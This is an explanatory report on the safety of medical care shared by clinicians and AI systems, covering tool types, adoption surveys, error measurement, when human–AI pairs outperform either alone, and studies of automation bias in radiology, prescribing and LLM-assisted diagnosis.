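# Safety and resilience checks for care shared by clinicians and AI systems

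## How clinicians and AI systems share the care of a patient

Clinicians now examine, diagnose and treat many of their patients with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, software that finds patterns in large amounts of data and applies them to new cases. Some of these systems mark suspicious spots on scans. Others estimate risks, answer doctors' typed questions, or take a patient's history before the clinician arrives. Most are a form of clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. Hospitals were already using decision support to warn of drug interactions decades ago, but the older programs mostly applied fixed rules to narrow questions, and clinicians made nearly all of the judgments.

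That division of labour is shifting. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing an AI system's output, which they accept, reject or revise as the last check before it reaches the patient. This is safe only if clinicians review well, and AHRQ cautions that they do not always do so. Judging the safety of shared care therefore requires asking what errors the clinician and the AI system each make, whether the other catches them, and what happens to the patient when either fails.

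### The tools and what each hands over

An image reader analyses an X-ray, a scan, a photograph of skin or a microscope slide. It gives the clinician a mark on the image, a label such as "suspected lung cancer", or a score, and in some departments it also reorders the queue so that the radiologist sees suspicious scans first. A risk score uses measurements already in the record, such as age, pulse and blood results, to estimate a probability, for example that the patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician sees the probability, sometimes with an alarm when it crosses a threshold, but often has little idea which measurements most affected it.

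A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. It can give a clinician a page of fluent prose on possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. Some clinicians ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Others use clinical products that search medical articles and guidelines and base their answers on what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Searching first seems to reduce harmful errors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 LLMs with four clinical retrieval tools on questions that general doctors put to specialists, and the retrieval tools had the lowest rates of potentially harmful error.

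Background checkers run automatically inside the electronic patient record. They compare what the clinician orders or writes with the rest of the record and show a warning when something looks wrong or missing. Most of the time they show no warning, and the clinician has to know whether this means that the software checked the order and found no problem, or that it does not check orders of that kind.

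Finally, some systems interview patients, by text or by voice, and give the clinician a written history, often with a suggested diagnosis or level of urgency. This output is harder to verify than a mark on a scan. A radiologist can check the mark by looking at the same scan, but a doctor who needs the answer to a question the software never asked has to interview the patient again.

### How widely clinicians use them

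The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) provides the broadest recent American figures, based on responses from 1,692 physicians in January and February. It found that 72% had at least one AI tool in their own work, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline that over 80% of physicians use AI is based on a total of 81%, which includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, three times its level in 2024. Help with diagnosis grew more slowly, from 12% to 17%. These figures cover AI of every kind, so they give only an upper bound on the use of LLMs.

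The best figures on clinicians' use of LLMs come from usage logs. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, researchers there and at Brigham and Women's Hospital counted 355 active users of OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering platform, in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis for 13.9%. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that 952,008 clinicians in the same study, including 556,200 physicians, submitted 271 million queries over the two and a half years. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data but did not fund the work.

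About 70% of surgeons' queries in that study were on non-surgical topics, and 73% of anesthesiologists' queries were outside anesthesiology. This is a sensible way to use a reference tool, but it means that clinicians often consult the AI on topics where they are least able to notice a wrong answer.

British figures are rougher. Blease, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed general practitioners (GPs) for *Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption and the Future of the Primary Care Profession*, and 522 of 1,004 respondents (52%) were classed as users of generative AI (appendix, *Comparison of Study Sample with the General Medical Council (GMC) Registry*). The questionnaire (*Appendix 2. Survey Questions*) asked whether GPs had ever used such tools in any aspect of practice, including AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of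 the share of GPs who diagnose with an LLM. A small snapshot survey in the Royal College of Physicians' *‘The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI’* gives a closer measure: 69% of 305 UK physicians said they use personal access to tools like ChatGPT for clinical questions.

The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that 49% used an AI tool for work, but only 37% called AI tools trustworthy. In the United States, 19% called them trustworthy.

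### One patient, three arrangements

Arrangements for sharing a case differ in who judges first, who sees the other's answer, and who makes the final decision. Clinicians can use the same AI system in quite different arrangements, and the arrangement matters for safety at least as much as the choice of system.

In this example, a 58-year-old woman with a burning pain behind the breastbone is having a heart attack that isn't obvious. Her first electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, looks nearly normal. Her first blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is done too early to detect a rise. A second test a few hours later would detect it.

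Suppose she goes to a hospital where the AI assesses patients first. Software combines the tracing with her early results, and the screen shows "low risk" before the doctor has met her. The doctor then examines her and makes the final decision, usually with a legal duty to oversee the AI's output. If the doctor orders the second troponin test anyway, the AI's error does no harm. But having seen "low risk" before the examination, the doctor is at risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to take the lack of an alert as reassurance, without weighing contrary evidence.

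In another hospital, the doctor assesses the woman first, suspects acid reflux and writes the discharge order. An AI checker running in the background compares the order with her record, finds only one troponin result and displays a warning. The doctor still decides, but the dangerous error in this case is the doctor's own. The woman's safety depends on whether the checker is designed to catch a missing repeat test, and on whether the doctor reads the warning or dismisses it out of habit after seeing many others. If no warning appears, the doctor may wrongly assume that the AI agrees with the discharge.

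She may also never reach a hospital. An interview system on her phone asks about the pain. It directs urgent cases to an ambulance, passes doubtful ones to a nurse, and gives the rest advice on its own. The system assesses everyone first and makes the final decision for anyone it does not pass to the nurse. If it wrongly classes her pain as indigestion, no clinician sees that answer, and nobody can notice the error until she gets worse.

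The AI makes the same mistake at the first hospital and on the phone. At the hospital a doctor has a chance to catch it, though a compromised one, and on the phone no one does. (Clinician and AI can also judge separately, with neither seeing the other's answer until both have committed to one. This keeps the two opinions independent, at the price of doing the work twice.)

### Counting the errors

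Comparing arrangements requires counting errors, and medicine has standard measures for this. In an invented example, 1,000 people come to an emergency department with chest pain, and 100 of them are having a heart attack. An AI system marks each patient "likely" or "unlikely" to be having one.

| | Heart attack (100 patients) | No heart attack (900 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks "likely" | 90 | 180 |
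| AI marks "unlikely" | 10 | 720 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the test identifies, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test clears, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Moving the threshold for "likely" raises one and lowers the other, so whoever sets it chooses whether the department will see more missed cases or more false alarms.

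The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common the condition is, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. Of the 270 patients marked "likely", only 90, or one in three, are having a heart attack. In a clinic where 10 patients in 1,000 have the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 9 true alarms and 198 false ones. A clinician there would quite quickly, and reasonably, learn to discount the alarms, and would then probably discount some of the 9 true ones too.

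Sensitivity and specificity describe findings, but clinicians harm patients by doing something they should not have done (an error of commission) or failing to do something they should have done (an error of omission). If the doctors in the example followed the AI every time, 10 patients would go without treatment they need (omission) and up to 180 would get tests, drugs or a hospital bed they do not need (commission). However, the accuracy of a finding does not fully determine whether the care is right. A doctor can diagnose the heart attack correctly and still prescribe a drug to which the patient is allergic, or forget to arrange follow-up.

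For this reason it's useful to score whole plans, action by action, as Wu and colleagues did. They started from 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, changed details that could identify the patients, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take in response. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. Actions with ratings in between carry no penalty, and an error counts as more severe the further the action's rating is from 5. For a simple urinary tract infection, the right plan might include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back, while recommending opioids or a referral to the emergency room would be an error of commission.

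Depending on the model, the plans contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Every model did better than doing nothing, which carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

The share of omissions is probably somewhat inflated. The grading software often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may well handle without prompting. But even a smaller share would be a problem for shared care, because omissions are harder to catch than errors such as a wrong drug, which the doctor can see in the plan and question. A doctor can notice that a crucial test is missing only by already knowing that the plan should include it.

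### Why a test of the AI alone falls short

A doctor who uses an AI system with a sensitivity of 90% may still catch fewer than 90% of heart attacks. Suppose that the doctors in the example catch 80 of the 100 heart attacks without help. If they act whenever either they or the AI suspect a heart attack, the pair misses only the patients whom both miss. That is 10 patients if the doctors also miss everyone the AI misses, and none if they catch all of them. This rule also produces at least the AI's own 180 false alarms. If the doctors act only when both they and the AI suspect a heart attack, the pair misses between 20 and 30 patients. The pair's sensitivity can therefore be anywhere from 70% to 100%, depending on the rule and on how many patients both miss. These figures assume that the doctors judge as they would have without the AI, which is doubtful once they have seen its answer.

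Wu and colleagues also showed the gap with real physicians in a randomised study. Each of 101 generalists wrote management plans for six of the cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, an LLM from OpenAI, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but the assisted physicians still scored below leading LLMs working alone. Some never opened the chat, and those who did exchanged 1.8 rounds of messages on average. Physicians left out many appropriate recommendations that the LLM made in the chats. If they had included everything the LLM suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the LLM's suggestions alone.

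So the LLM's solo score would have been a poor predictor of how well its users did. It is less clear how much of the shortfall would affect patients, since the scoring rewards completeness and a busy physician may leave steps out of a written plan that they would take anyway. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), which summarizes an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. It advises clinicians who assess an AI workflow to consider whether the AI will work alone or under review.

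In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators have largely used hypothetical or exam-style questions rather than the ones physicians ask at work. Their own blinded evaluation uses 620 real queries that physicians in 30 specialties had submitted to OpenEvidence. This makes the questions realistic, but finding out what physicians do with the answers requires a different experiment in which physicians use them.

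## When a clinician and an AI system together do better than either alone

An experiment can compare clinicians who use an AI system with clinicians working unaided, which shows whether the AI helped. A stricter baseline is the clinician or the AI alone, whichever does better. A pair that beats this baseline shows complementarity, which *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of AI in imaging, likewise describes as performance exceeding that of the radiologist or the AI alone.

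The two baselines, doctors alone and the AI alone, can give opposite impressions of the same product. Suppose that doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly unaided, and 88% with the help of an AI system that would score 90% by itself. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise an eight-point improvement, yet the doctors and AI together score two points lower than the AI alone. There may still be good reasons to keep doctors in charge, since the law may require it and the score doesn't measure their work in examining patients, explaining diagnoses and following up. But those reasons are not evidence that the doctors' involvement makes diagnoses more accurate.

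### What a gain requires

A clinician and an AI system can do better together than either alone only if they err on different cases and, when they disagree, choose the right answer often enough. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, each a yes-or-no question, the clinician errs in 200 and the AI in 100. If their errors are independent, the AI also errs in 10% of the 200 cases the clinician gets wrong, so both are wrong in 20 cases.

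| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 720 | 80 |
| Clinician wrong | 180 | 20 |

The two agree in 740 cases, including 20 in which they share the same wrong answer and have no sign of the error. In the other 260, exactly one of them is right. The AI is right in 180 of these disagreements, or 69%, so a pair that always sided with it would make the same 100 errors as the AI alone. The pair does better than the AI only if it settles more than 69% of disagreements correctly.

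To beat the unaided clinician, the pair needs to settle far fewer disagreements correctly, just over 80 of the 260, or 31%. Tossing a coin would be enough, since the pair would then make about 150 errors, against the clinician's 200. So when a trial finds that clinicians improve with an AI system that is better than they are, this is weak evidence that they use its advice with any discernment. A pair that settles 60% of disagreements correctly makes 124 errors, which is much better than the clinician but worse than the AI. At 80% it makes 72, fewer than either alone.

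Independence is a generous assumption. Some cases are hard for everyone, and then the clinician and the AI share more of their errors. If the clinician makes *c* errors, the AI makes *a*, and *b* of these fall on the same cases, the share of disagreements that the pair must settle correctly to match the AI is (*c* − *b*) / (*a* + *c* − 2*b*). With 200 and 100 errors as before:

| Errors shared | Only the AI right | Only the clinician right | Share to settle correctly to match the AI | Fewest errors the pair can make |
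|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 20 |
| 60 | 140 | 40 | 78% | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100 |

In the bottom row, the clinician is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, so the pair can at best match the AI, by following it every time.

For example, a doctor and an AI system may both miss the woman's hidden heart attack if they rely on the same nearly normal tracing and the same early blood test. Repeating the troponin test would help her more than getting another opinion on the first result.

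(The arithmetic is tidier than practice. When the question is open, such as "what is the diagnosis?", the two can disagree and both be wrong. A discussion may also lead them to an answer that neither had at the start.)

### Whether their errors differ

There is decent evidence that clinicians and AI systems fail on different cases. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a trade report on research published in August 2026, says that the AI outperformed people when signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when an image contained atypical features or artifacts (marks unrelated to the disease). A clinician and an AI system working together could make use of this difference, provided the clinician recognises which kind of image they are looking at.

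Clinicians also know things that the AI doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI lacked, or both. On average, the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement from AI predictions to two mistakes by the radiologists, who gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

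The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 70%, and the AI also says 70%. If the two judgments were independent and the chance beforehand was 50%, together they would raise it to about 84%. If both are based on the same shadow, the chance is still 70%. A radiologist who takes the agreement as confirmation will be overconfident and will have no reason to look again when both are wrong.

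Software can combine the answers instead. Nikolas Zöller of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and colleagues (2025) tried this with vignettes (written patient cases) from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors work through them. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, they simulated groups of doctors and LLMs on more than 2,100 vignettes, and the mixed groups were significantly more accurate than groups of only doctors or only LLMs. *Editor's Pick*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that even one clinician and one LLM together were more accurate than either alone.

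Combining physicians and LLMs helps only if they make different errors, and in Zöller's data physicians often had the right diagnosis when the LLMs failed. The advantage of combining them was clearest on open-ended questions with many possible answers. A likely reason is that a doctor and an LLM that are both wrong seldom name the same disease, so when they agree, they are probably correct. Agreement is weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, where two wrong answers are always the same.

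This is the best evidence here that doctors and LLMs together can diagnose better than either alone, but the simulation left out the hardest part of shared care, which is a doctor reading an LLM's answer and deciding whether to believe it. Two of the study's co-authors founded the Human Diagnosis Project and have a financial interest in it, so a replication on other data would be welcome.

### Whether people pick the right answer

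Results are worse when people do the choosing. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

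On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. They illustrate this with experiments by one research group, which used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%.

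We can roughly check this explanation by estimating how often people settled disagreements with the AI correctly, assuming that the two made errors independently and that the pair kept every answer they agreed on. The bird-watchers had to settle 61% of disagreements correctly to match the better of the two working alone, and they settled about 86%. The review readers needed 69% and managed about 60%. The required percentage was only slightly higher for the reviews, so most of the difference in results between the tasks came from how well people chose. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis, though two tasks are limited evidence.

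It is uncertain how much of this carries over to medicine. Some of the experiments used doctors, but others used students or people doing small online jobs, and results varied enormously between experiments. The method also slightly underrates combinations, because it compares them with the better of two measured scores, which is more likely than the other to have been raised by luck. This bias can hardly explain a gap of half a standard deviation where the AI was stronger.

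*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, offers another reason not to treat the result as a general rule. It argues that poor conditions for learning in such research keep people from adapting how they work with the AI. A radiologist who uses one system for two years and hears how the patients fared might learn where it fails, but a study participant who sees 30 pictures in an afternoon probably won't. The argument is plausible, but testing it still requires experiments that compare people with and without feedback.

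*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the early trial that drew medicine's attention to the problem. In late 2023, the trial randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use conventional resources, such as Google and medical reference works, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six difficult vignettes based on real patients. For each vignette, they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored the whole answer.

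The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for physicians without it. After adjustment the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or none. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, higher than either group's median.

The 92% should be interpreted with caution. It comes from three runs through the same six cases with a prompt that the researchers had refined, while the physicians had to work out for themselves what to type. Of the 25 physicians who got GPT-4, 16 had never used it, had used it only once, or used it less than once a month. The scoring also rewarded a thorough list of findings, which an LLM produces easily but a physician with an hour for six cases may cut short. Even so, GPT-4 could do well on these cases, and access to it made little difference to the physicians' answers.

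epocrates summarises a later study that seems to show a far wider gap. On written cases about managing patients, a newer LLM reached a median of 89%, against 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources. But the physicians were using the older model. The 89% doesn't reveal how they would have done with the newer one, and so it can't settle whether they would have added to it or held it back.

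### Plans that two parties can add to

A diagnosis often requires choosing one answer, such as whether a patient is having a heart attack, but a management plan can combine suggestions. If the doctor suggests a blood test and the AI suggests a follow-up visit, the plan can include both. Vaccaro and colleagues found tentative evidence of a similar pattern across a broader range of tasks. When people chose from fixed options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by an effect size of 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, although that gain could be due to chance.

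NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), which Wu and colleagues built from real questions to specialists, is a good benchmark for testing whether a clinician and an AI system do better together than either alone. Most of the severe errors in the LLMs' plans were omissions, which a second party can correct by adding what is missing.

The benchmark covers ten specialties. It has 100 core cases and 1,000 variants, in which physicians changed the wording or details to see whether a model's advice held up. The main score combines the share of the advice that is appropriate with the share of appropriate care that the advice covers. A severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one, and a moderate error counts 8 times as much. Nearly all models scored lower on the second share, which is consistent with the many omissions.

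The physicians in Wu and colleagues' randomised study did better with AI than without it but worse than the leading LLMs alone, so the AI helped without producing complementarity. One reason is that physicians often didn't use it. In the two conditions that offered a chat with GPT-5.4, they sent it at least one message for 222 of 404 plans. Longer conversations were not associated with better plans. Physicians who used the AI scored higher than those who didn't, but they had chosen to use it, and they may have differed in skill or had easier cases.

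Physicians who used the chat still left out much of its good advice. Wu and colleagues calculated that plans combining everything from the physician and the chat would have scored higher than either one's plan alone, so each must have supplied something the other missed.

That calculation is the strongest sign of complementarity in NOHARM, but complementarity requires beating the AI at its best. The combined plans beat GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it, often with one or two short messages. The same LLM might well have scored higher with the full case and the instructions that Wu and colleagues wrote for their benchmark. In their scoring, Wu and colleagues also rated harm to patients but left out money and strain on the health system. A real clinic has to find the staff and appointments for each extra test and visit, so a physician who leaves out a marginally useful step may be making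 a sensible choice.

Still, the physicians do not seem to have omitted these actions merely to be economical, since specialists had rated the actions appropriate and the physicians had been told to write a complete plan. Showing doctors each AI suggestion missing from their draft, and asking them to accept or reject it, would probably restore some of the omitted actions. It would also test whether doctors skip good advice because they disagree with it or because they overlook it in a page of text.

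Wu and colleagues also tested teams of AI systems, using three leading LLMs. A model revised its own plan, revised another model's plan, or merged plans that several models had written separately. These teams did not always improve on the best single model, and the gains depended on a strong model making the final revision. Models did better when they reviewed a plan from another company's model than when they reviewed their own, by 2.6 percentage points on average, which suggests that models from different companies share fewer errors.

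Much as with people, a second opinion is useful when its source has different weaknesses, and it can do damage when a weaker party makes the final decision. *Beyond autonomy*, an essay on AI in medical teams, cites a Stanford study in which combining the individually best AI agents reduced diagnostic accuracy from 77.4% to 67.7%.

### Whether a hospital can tell

A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians make an AI system's results better or worse needs the four numbers in the first table above for its own patients: how often both are right, only the clinician is right, only the AI is right, and neither is right. The hospital can't get these numbers from published averages, because they depend on who the clinicians are, what conditions the patients have and which version of the software is running.

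In principle, a hospital can measure this simply, using past cases in which the correct answer later became clear. Clinicians who don't know the outcomes judge the cases without the AI, and the AI judges them separately. Comparing their errors shows how much they overlap and the best result the pair could achieve. Other clinicians then judge the same cases with the AI, which shows how many disagreements they settle correctly.

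The first obstacle is having too few cases. With error rates like those in the invented example, 1,000 cases yield about 260 disagreements, enough for the hospital to estimate the share its clinicians settle correctly to within about 6 percentage points. With 100 cases, there are only about 26 disagreements, and the margin grows to about 18 points. An estimate of 69% could then mean that the clinicians do little better than a coin toss or that their judgment is excellent. If a disease affects 1% of patients, even the larger sample would include only about 10 people who have it. A single hospital could get a usable estimate for common fractures, but for rare cancers it would have to pool cases with other hospitals.

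The hospital may also not know the true answer. If the clinician and the AI both cleared a patient who then had a heart attack in another town, the hospital may record both judgments as correct. A hospital that relies on its own records will therefore tend to underestimate how often both are wrong. Management plans often have no single right answer. Wu and colleagues needed three physicians to rate every possible action, and few hospitals could repeat that for each new product.

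A hospital choosing between leading AI products learns little about the safety of their advice from their scores on tests of knowledge. Across all the models that Wu and colleagues tested, scores on general and medical benchmarks typically accounted for 62% of the variation in NOHARM scores, but only 20% among the better half of the models.

An overall result could also mislead. If the AI is better on subtle disease and the clinician is better on images with artifacts, the clinician's judgment may improve results for one group of patients and worsen them for another, while the average shows no effect. The hospital would have to analyze the groups separately, with fewer cases in each.

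The results are also dated, because none of these trials used the strongest models of late 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments mostly predate the clinical use of LLMs, Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, and even GPT-5.4, which Wu and colleagues' physicians used in April 2026, has stronger successors. The scores for AI alone are therefore probably too low for current systems. That doesn't necessarily mean clinicians who use these systems also do better, because in the trials physicians' answers often didn't reflect what a good model could do.

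Better models also make complementarity harder. Suppose the AI in the invented example improves from 100 errors in 1,000 cases to 20, while the clinician still makes 200 and the errors remain independent. The clinician is now right and the AI wrong in only 16 cases, down from 80, and the pair has to settle more than 92% of its disagreements correctly to beat the AI alone. A clinician could meet that standard with information the AI never had, such as what the patient said while leaving the room, but is unlikely to meet it by rereading the same scan and trusting instinct.

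## Automation bias: following AI advice that is wrong

In the invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician was right and the AI was wrong in 80. Each time the clinician follows the AI's advice in one of these 80 cases, the patient suffers an error that the clinician would not have made alone.

### What counts as automation bias

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation research. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard definition, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A clinician with this bias relies on the AI's output instead of looking at the evidence and thinking about it.

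Automation bias takes two forms. In the commission form, the clinician acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor sends home the woman with the hidden heart attack because the screen shows "low risk". In the omission form, the clinician misses a problem because the AI did not flag it, as when the doctor discharges her because the background checker showed no warning. These names describe the clinician's response to the AI, which doesn't always match the type of error in care. In both examples, the error in care is an omission because the woman doesn't get her second troponin test.

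Complacency is closely related to automation bias. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire to measure complacency, describes it as monitoring an automated system too little, with failures as a result. A radiologist who stops opening the scans that the AI has cleared is complacent. If the radiologist instead opens a scan, looks at the tumour and still reports the scan as clear because the AI did, that is automation bias without complacency. Lyell and colleagues cite human-factors studies in which people viewed all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. With the omission form of automation bias, it's often impossible to tell the two apart unless someone records where the clinician looked.

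Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer seen, which can come from any source, including a referral letter or the clinician's own first guess. Sensible use of advice is easily mistaken for anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, but two independent estimates of equal quality deserve equal weight, so 0.44 is not in itself evidence of bias.

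### A tool that is right 95% of the time and wrong today

Suppose that 95% of the patients whom the software labels "low risk" are not having a heart attack. The doctor follows the label, and the woman turns out to be one of the other 5%. The bad outcome doesn't show that the doctor was biased. If the doctor examined her properly and found nothing that contradicted the label, believing it was reasonable trust in a usually reliable source. (Discharging her might still be a poor decision, since a 5% chance of a heart attack is enough to justify another blood test.)

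Now suppose that she is sweating and the pain has spread to her arm, and that the software doesn't take this into account. Suppose also that 40% of patients who are having a heart attack have both symptoms, compared with 5% of those who aren't. Of 1,000 patients labelled "low risk", 50 are having a heart attack, and 20 of these have both symptoms. About 48 of the other 950 also have both. The chance that she is having a heart attack is therefore about 20 in 68, or roughly 30%.

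The 95% was correct for the average patient with that label, but it no longer applies to her. A doctor who notices the sweating and still relies on the 95% fits the definition of automation bias. So does a doctor who never asks where the pain has spread because the label seems to make the question unnecessary.

Researchers mostly count how often people follow wrong advice. That count includes cases of reasonable trust as well as bias. To separate them, researchers need to know what contrary evidence the clinician had and whether they looked at it.

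### What happens when the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
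|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers are out of date, and even in 2023 they were a poor guide to clinical practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the advice was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest. And because every image came with a suggestion, we can't tell from the table how many of the errors the radiologists would have made unaided.

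Lyell and colleagues had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribe drugs for nine invented patients in a simulated electronic system. Every patient's list contained one clearly dangerous drug order. The software flagged that order for three patients, missed it and flagged a safe drug instead for another three, and gave no alerts for the remaining three, which served as the unaided condition. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and they had a drug reference inside the system with instructions to check it.

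| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous order | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

So wrong alerts left the students well below their own unaided level, in both the omission form (first row) and the commission form (second row). One flaw in the study is that the software made both mistakes with the same patient. A student who had just dealt with a false alarm may have assumed that it was the only error to find, which would inflate the effect in the first row.

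The most direct evidence on the omission form in experienced clinicians is an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI marks. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also fixated on these cancers less often and for less time. The definition describes this reduced looking, which most experiments do not measure. The study was small, though, and used cases chosen to contain many AI errors.

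Rosbach and colleagues found much less harm. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side when the AI's estimate was wrong. In another 29, the AI's correct estimate moved an expert from wrong to right, and estimates were on average closer to the truth with the AI. The 7% is hard to interpret. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the experts gave way in more than 7% of the cases where the advice was wrong. But some of the 38 would probably have changed sides on a second look without any AI, because estimates of this kind vary a lot.

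*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, adds that the experts were mostly unwilling to accept advice that contradicted their first judgment, whether or not the advice was right. For these pathologists, under-reliance may have been at least as large a problem as automation bias.

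There is also some evidence from real care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Wrong advice from an LLM

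*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports the main trial with an LLM, which took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

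Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

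The averages seem to include the three vignettes on which both groups got unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted fall on the three with errors in the advice was about 23 points, twice the overall difference of 11.6.

It would be easy to conclude that training physicians about AI is useless, but the trial can't show that. As Sánchez notes, it had no untrained physicians for comparison, and they might have done even worse. (Qazi's second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests prompts meant to make physicians match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.)

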